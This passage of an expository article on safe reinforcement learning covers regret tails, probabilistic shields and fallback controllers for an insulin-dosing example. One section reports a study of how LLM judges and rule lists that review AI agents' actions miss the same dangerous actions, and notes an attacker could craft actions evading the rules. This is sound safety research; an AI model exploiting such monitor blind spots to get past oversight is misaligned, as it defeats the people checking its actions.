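for large x up to a fraction of T. The approximation concerns how fast the probability falls and can be off by a sizeable factor. Since average regret is so low, Markov's inequality already limits the probability of a regret proportional to T to about ln(T)/T. The optimised algorithms come close to that limit, so their tail is nearly as heavy as their average permits.

The usual cause is bad luck at the start. A common type of algorithm, called UCB, gives each treatment an optimistic estimate, the highest cure rate still reasonably compatible with its results, and chooses the treatment with the highest estimate. In a simple version, a treatment that has failed all n of its patients has the estimate

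1 − t^(−1/n)

when t patients have been treated in total. If A fails its first eight patients, this estimate doesn't get back to 68% until about patient 9,000. Nearly everyone until then gets B, at a cost of about 1,100 cures. B's results look perfectly normal throughout, so nothing prompts the algorithm to try A again sooner.

The probability of eight failures in a row is 0.2⁸, or about one in 390,000. Each further failure has a probability of one in five and makes the wait about 3.1 times longer, so the probability of a wait longer than x falls roughly as x^(−1.41). This matches the exponent Fan and Glynn calculate for these cure rates. If B cured 76% of patients instead, the exponent would be −1.13, closer to the −1 of the 1/x tail.

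The tail gets heavier if the algorithm's assumptions are wrong. Suppose A still cures 80% of patients overall, but the chance of a cure drops to 50% after a failure. Failures then come in streaks, and the exponent rises to −0.61. Even average regret, which the algorithm's designers optimised, now grows as a power of T instead of logarithmically.

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more. They multiply the logarithm that controls the optimistic estimates by 1 + b, which multiplies the tail exponent by the same factor. With b = 1, A's estimate after eight failures is 1 − t^(−2/8), which returns to 68% after about 95 patients instead of 9,000. But the algorithm also gives treatment B to about twice as many patients on average, around 460 out of 10,000. That is a serious drawback if the trial runs thousands of times and someone can pool the results, but a single hospital might well accept it.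 The extra exploration also gives some protection against wrong assumptions.

Other algorithms sacrifice more average performance to make very large regret much less likely. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) describes a policy whose average regret is of order √T in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors, and whose probability of very large regret is around exp(−c√T) for some constant c. For 10,000 patients, √T is 100 and ln(T) is about 9, though regret also depends on the constants multiplying these terms. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) studies the best achievable trade-off between average regret and the probability of very large regret.

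The 1/x result applies only to bandits where the best option's early results can be so bad that they would be almost as unlikely from an option that barely beats its rival. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, show that this condition fails for two broad classes of rewards, including all those confined to a fixed range. The treatment problem's rewards, cure or failure, are confined in this way, which is why its exponent was −1.41 instead of −1.

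*Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this work to problems with several states and decisions. It gives tail bounds on regret for two standard types of algorithm. A setting balances low average regret against a wider range over which the tail stays light. The bounds cover regret accumulated over a whole training run, not the returns of the finished policy.

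## Average-performance guarantees as one safety component

Ruling out rare failures can take tens of thousands of runs, and some failures appear only after people start using a policy. A guarantee on average performance helps much earlier, because a clinic can use old records alone to reject a dosing policy that is worse on average before any patient receives a dose from it. In the diabetes simulation, the algorithm with such a test never made the policy worse, while the one without it often did.

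A policy can pass this test and still harm patients in several ways. The table pairs each kind of failure with a component that addresses it.

| Failure | Example for an insulin controller | Component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare bad runs | One day in 100 ends in a seizure | A limit on the probability of a dangerous day |
| Wrong reward | The score ignores weight gain, a side effect of insulin | Separate records of harm, and doctors who review a sample of days |
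| Changed conditions | Patients exercise more in summer | Monitoring, with a rule for withdrawing the policy |
| Faults during operation | A glucose sensor sticks at a high reading | A shield with its own sensor and a trusted fallback |
| Irreversible acts | An overdose, which nobody can take back out | A cap on every dose that only a doctor can override |

### A combined design

Suppose a clinic wants to introduce a learned dosing policy with all of these protections. It could proceed as follows:

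1. Test the mean. The clinic runs the high-confidence test described earlier on its recorded days and keeps the old rule if the new policy fails.
2. Limit bad days. It adds a chance constraint, for example that at most one patient-day in 1,000 may include a dangerous low. Old records can expose a policy that clearly breaks this limit, but by the 3/n rule, showing that a policy complies takes at least 3,000 clean days.
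3. Add a shield. Before each injection, a separate program checks the proposed dose. If the dose looks unsafe, a simple rule that doctors trust gives a small dose or none.
4. Monitor the policy in use, and decide in advance what will trigger its withdrawal.
5. Release it in stages, say to 10 patients for 30 days, then to 100, then to 1,000.

Staged release limits how many people a bad policy can affect. If 5% of patient-days turn out to be dangerous, a one-month first stage will include about 15 of them, compared with about 1,500 if all 1,000 patients had started at once.

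The first stage might withdraw a policy at its second dangerous day. If days are independent, a policy exactly at the limit of one dangerous day in 1,000 has a 3.7% chance of being withdrawn during the stage's 300 patient-days. A policy with ten times that risk has an 80% chance. One in five such policies would reach the second stage, where about 30 of the 3,000 patient-days would be dangerous.

Monitoring can't protect the first patient who gets hurt, so for irreversible harm the clinic has to rely on the shield and the dose cap, which act before the injection.

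### How a shield decides

A shield lists the allowed actions for each state. A *probabilistic* shield calculates, for each action, the probability that the run will become unsafe even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

Suppose doses of 2, 4 and 6 units carry risks of 0.2%, 0.8% and 3%, and the threshold is 1%. If the policy proposes 4 units, the patient gets 4, even though 2 would be safer. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield this way, allowing it to change an action only when that action isn't allowed. If the policy proposes 6 units, the system has to replace that dose, and can use either the allowed dose that the agent rates highest or the one closest to the proposal.

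For a policy that randomises, *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) rescales the probabilities of the allowed actions:

shielded probability of a = π(a | s) / Z if the shield allows a, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability that the policy gives to allowed actions. Suppose a policy chooses 2, 4 and 6 units with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. If the shield blocks 6 units, the policy would choose 2 units 40% of the time and 4 units 60% of the time. If the shield allows no actions, a default policy takes over.

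A risk threshold for each decision doesn't limit the risk of the whole run to the same figure. Under a 1% threshold, each of three daily doses could carry a risk of nearly 1%, which adds up to almost 3% a day. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) ignore the risk already taken to keep the calculation manageable.

Other systems replace the whole controller instead of a single action. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common design with a high-performance controller that has no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. In the insulin example, it can't wait until blood sugar is low, because stopping further doses doesn't remove the insulin already injected. Engineers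 therefore try to prove which states the safe controller can recover from. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that if engineers can prove this only for a small set of states, the monitor has to switch more often than necessary.

A shield also needs a model of what each action leads to. Galesloot and colleagues estimate one from old records and put a margin of error around every transition probability:

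margin = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

N is the number of times the action appears in that state, and δ is the permitted chance, over the draw of the data, that the margin is too small. With δ = 0.001 and 100 records, the margin is nearly 20 percentage points. Even if the action never led to an unsafe state in the records, its risk could still be up to about 20%, so the shield would have to block it. Reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 38,000 records of that action in that state. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there were sometimes too few samples to construct any shield that met the required safety level.

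### Testing the policy that will actually run

Adding a shield can invalidate the test on the mean, because patients receive doses from a different policy from the one tested. Suppose a policy passed with an estimated return of 0.70 and a lower bound of 0.66, when the baseline's return was 0.65. The clinic then adds a shield that changes the dose on one day in ten, and those days score 0.2 instead of 0.7 because the patient gets too little insulin. The mean drops to 0.65 and the lower bound to about 0.61, which is below the baseline, so the shielded policy would have failed the test.

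The clinic should therefore design the shield first and test the policy and shield together. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) likewise measures performance by the return of the policy with its shield. Importance sampling still works if the clinic uses the candidate's action probabilities with the shield applied. In the earlier dosing example, the baseline gave the high dose 20% of the time and the candidate 60%. In states where the shield blocks the high dose, the shielded candidate always gives the low one, so a low-dose record gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and a high-dose record gets zero. This requires records of every input the shield uses. If the shield uses a new sensor, the clinic can't tell from old records when it would have blocked the high dose.

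The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that when a shield rejects an agent's action during training, the agent learn from the action the system executed as well as the rejected one.

Galesloot and colleagues combine a shield with SPIBB, the method that keeps the baseline's behaviour where data are scarce. They note that SPIBB guarantees only approximate improvement over a baseline assumed to be safe, which does not establish whether the resulting policy is actually safe. Their algorithm first uses the records to decide which actions to block, then improves the policy using only the remaining ones. The guarantee on the mean therefore applies to policies restricted to actions the shield allows. But the designer still has to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

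### Learned policies with and without a shield

High-scoring agents can break simple safety rules. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety properties for Atari games and tested seven trained agents on them. The agents used five well-known algorithms, including several of the best available. Each agent played from 30 starting points and satisfied a property only if none of those runs broke it.

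Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, 72 passed. Twenty-four properties failed for every agent, and only four held for all of them. In the game Assault, for example, every agent lost a life by letting its gun overheat, which it could have prevented by not firing for a moment.

Safety and score were correlated (0.69). Three of the four properties that every agent satisfied were necessary to reach even a tenth of a human's score, so training on the score produced safe behaviour mainly where the score depended on it. The overheating gun is better evidence of danger than the number of violations. That number overstates the danger somewhat, because the researchers chose the properties themselves and counted, for instance, any failure to bowl a strike as unsafe.

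Giacobbe and colleagues then added a shield that simulates the game a few steps ahead. It keeps the agent's preferred action if some safe continuation exists and otherwise tries the agent's next choice. If every action leads to a violation, it keeps the original choice. Looking five steps ahead, the shield eliminated all violations of the properties that depend only on recent actions, without retraining. The shield barely raised the agents' scores, which helps explain why training on the score hadn't removed the violations.

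Even with the shield, one agent still had no safe runs for 26 of the 43 properties, and another had none for 21. With 18 possible actions, there are about 1.9 million sequences of five steps and 3.6 trillion of ten. The shield usually finds a safe sequence quickly, but some mistakes happen too long before the violation for it to catch. In the bowling game, for example, a player makes the bad throw hundreds of frames before the ball misses every pin. The shield also had an exact copy of the game to experiment on, which a robot or an insulin pump doesn't have.

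A shield can matter most when conditions change. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), a learned policy balanced a pole on a cart with perfect safety, and adding a shield only lowered its reward. In longer runs, the unshielded policy still earned a good reward, but its probability of staying safe fell to essentially zero, while the shielded policy stayed 100% safe.

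Newer experiments also look at safety during training:

- In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crossed a grid where it could slip into lava. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% led to high reward early on and few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.
- Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, trained a safety filter that rejects actions likely to lead to failure or into situations its model can't predict well. On two simulated robot tasks, failures in training fell by a factor of at least 100 compared with three other methods, one of which limits average cost. A method with no safety mechanism earned higher returns on both tasks.
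- Galesloot and colleagues report that shielding improved both average and worst-case performance in most of their tests, especially with little data.

A shield can improve average performance even though it only takes options away. With little data, some bad actions look good by luck, and a shield can block them.

### When checks fail together

If three independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of those actions get past all three. But checks often fail for the same reason. If the policy and the shield read the same glucose sensor, a stuck sensor gives both the wrong reading. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that components can fail together when they share data or a learned representation. They also say that testing a policy in a simulator provides weaker evidence if the two aren't sufficiently independent.

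Let p be the miss rate of each check, and s the fraction of dangerous actions that a shared cause hides from all of them. If the n checks are otherwise independent,

joint miss rate = s + (1 − s) × ( (p − s) / (1 − s) )ⁿ

If p is 10% and the shared cause accounts for half of each check's misses, s is 5%:

| Number of checks | Joint miss rate, independent | Joint miss rate, half of misses shared |
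| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

When three checks share a cause of failure, they miss 50 times as many dangerous actions as expected from multiplying their individual miss rates, and adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different safety checks miss the same actions. The checks review what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database, and the test set contained 560 actions they should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. A list of fixed rules missed 13.4% by itself, but combined with one of the judges it missed 1.3%, about the rate expected if their errors were independent. Yang calculates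 that any two judges are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent checks, while the rules plus a judge are equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1.

This supports combining different kinds of checks instead of similar ones. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives the same reason for using different algorithms or sensors in autonomous vehicles and other machines. Yang's data don't show how much of the overlap comes from a weakness the judges share, because some actions may be hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

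A check's accuracy on its own is also a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, their miss rate fell by a fifth, but they caught no additional actions that a group of three judges had missed. On actions from an unfamiliar domain, the rules missed 52.9%. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the checks, and an attacker who knows the rules could write an action that none of them matches.

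### The costs of more components

False alarms add up because any one check can stop an action. If three independent checks each stop 2% of safe actions, together they stop 5.9%. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and each check misses 10% of those. Out of 100,000 actions, the checks will stop about 100 dangerous ones and 5,900 safe ones, so more than 98% of alarms are false. People who have to review every alarm may start approving actions without looking properly.

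A false alarm can also do harm. Withholding insulin protects against low blood sugar but lets blood sugar rise, so a shield that steps in too often may replace one danger with another. Jäger and colleagues mention that filters that correct individual actions can also cause *chattering*, or rapid switching back and forth. In experiments by Eisele and colleagues, the filter became too restrictive when they stopped rewarding it for allowing more actions, and the system stayed safe but performed worse.

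Extra components can also make people overconfident. Suppose a policy proposes something dangerous in one run out of 100, and a company uses three checks that each miss 10% of these proposals. If the company multiplies the miss rates, it expects harm in one run out of 100,000. But if half of each check's misses have a shared cause, the true figure is about one in 2,000. The company might then release the policy more widely than it would have with a single check and an accurate estimate.

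### Complete solution or one component?

Researchers who develop average-performance guarantees don't claim that these guarantees cover every safety problem. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* states that its framework doesn't give machines human-like values or prevent bad behaviour "that the user never considered". The early-stopping rule in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* addresses only one kind of failure.

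The expected-utility defence described earlier is the best argument that a correct objective would be enough. It assumes a reward that measures how good every outcome is, including disasters. Thomas and his co-authors accept that some choice of objective and permitted policies might, in principle, prevent all undesirable behaviour, but they object that users have no practical way to find it. Even with a penalty for injuring people, an algorithm with limited data can return a policy that injures someone. In their example of predicting job applicants' abilities, halving the right penalty left far too much discrimination, while doubling it made the predictions needlessly inaccurate.

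Expected-utility theory is also no argument against other safety components. A designer who wants the best expected outcome will often have good reason to add a shield, because sensors fail and estimates are uncertain.

Other researchers want guarantees about individual runs. Giacobbe and colleagues say that safety-critical uses require worst-case guarantees, whereas reinforcement learning optimises an average. Eisele and colleagues consider safety in expectation insufficient for problems such as collision avoidance, where a single violation can be catastrophic. This is a strong objection to relying on average performance, but their own methods only partly provide such guarantees. Giacobbe and colleagues' Atari shield guarantees safety at most a few steps ahead, and Eisele and colleagues' learned filter is only as reliable as its model.

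A third group of papers calls for several kinds of evidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that careful design, testing and formal verification complement one another, but can't guarantee that a system will meet only situations its designers anticipated. It therefore adds a monitor and a verified safe controller during operation. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) rejects what it calls the "unitary model", the search for one extremely dependable technique. Five techniques that each fail 1% of the time would all fail only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but the paper examines whether alignment techniques share causes of failure.

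A *safety case* can organise such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers in aviation, medical devices and defence software already have to make safety cases, which put the burden of proof on the developer. The report suggests that safety cases could also be useful for general-purpose AI. It also recommends overlapping layers of defence, but expresses doubt that these are sufficient, because they focus on preventing accidents.

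In a safety case for the insulin controller, the mean guarantee would support one claim, that average performance is no worse than before. The claim would hold with 95% confidence over the draw of the records, assuming that new patients resemble past ones. Monitoring would test that assumption. Using the guarantee this way is better than treating it as proof of safety because it shows which other claims still need evidence.

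When the clinic retrains the policy, it has to repeat the test on the mean, because that test applies to only one policy. The argument for the shield can stay the same if it holds regardless of which policy proposes the actions. Many engineers hope it does, but *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that nobody had stated precisely when this is true, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the necessary conditions.
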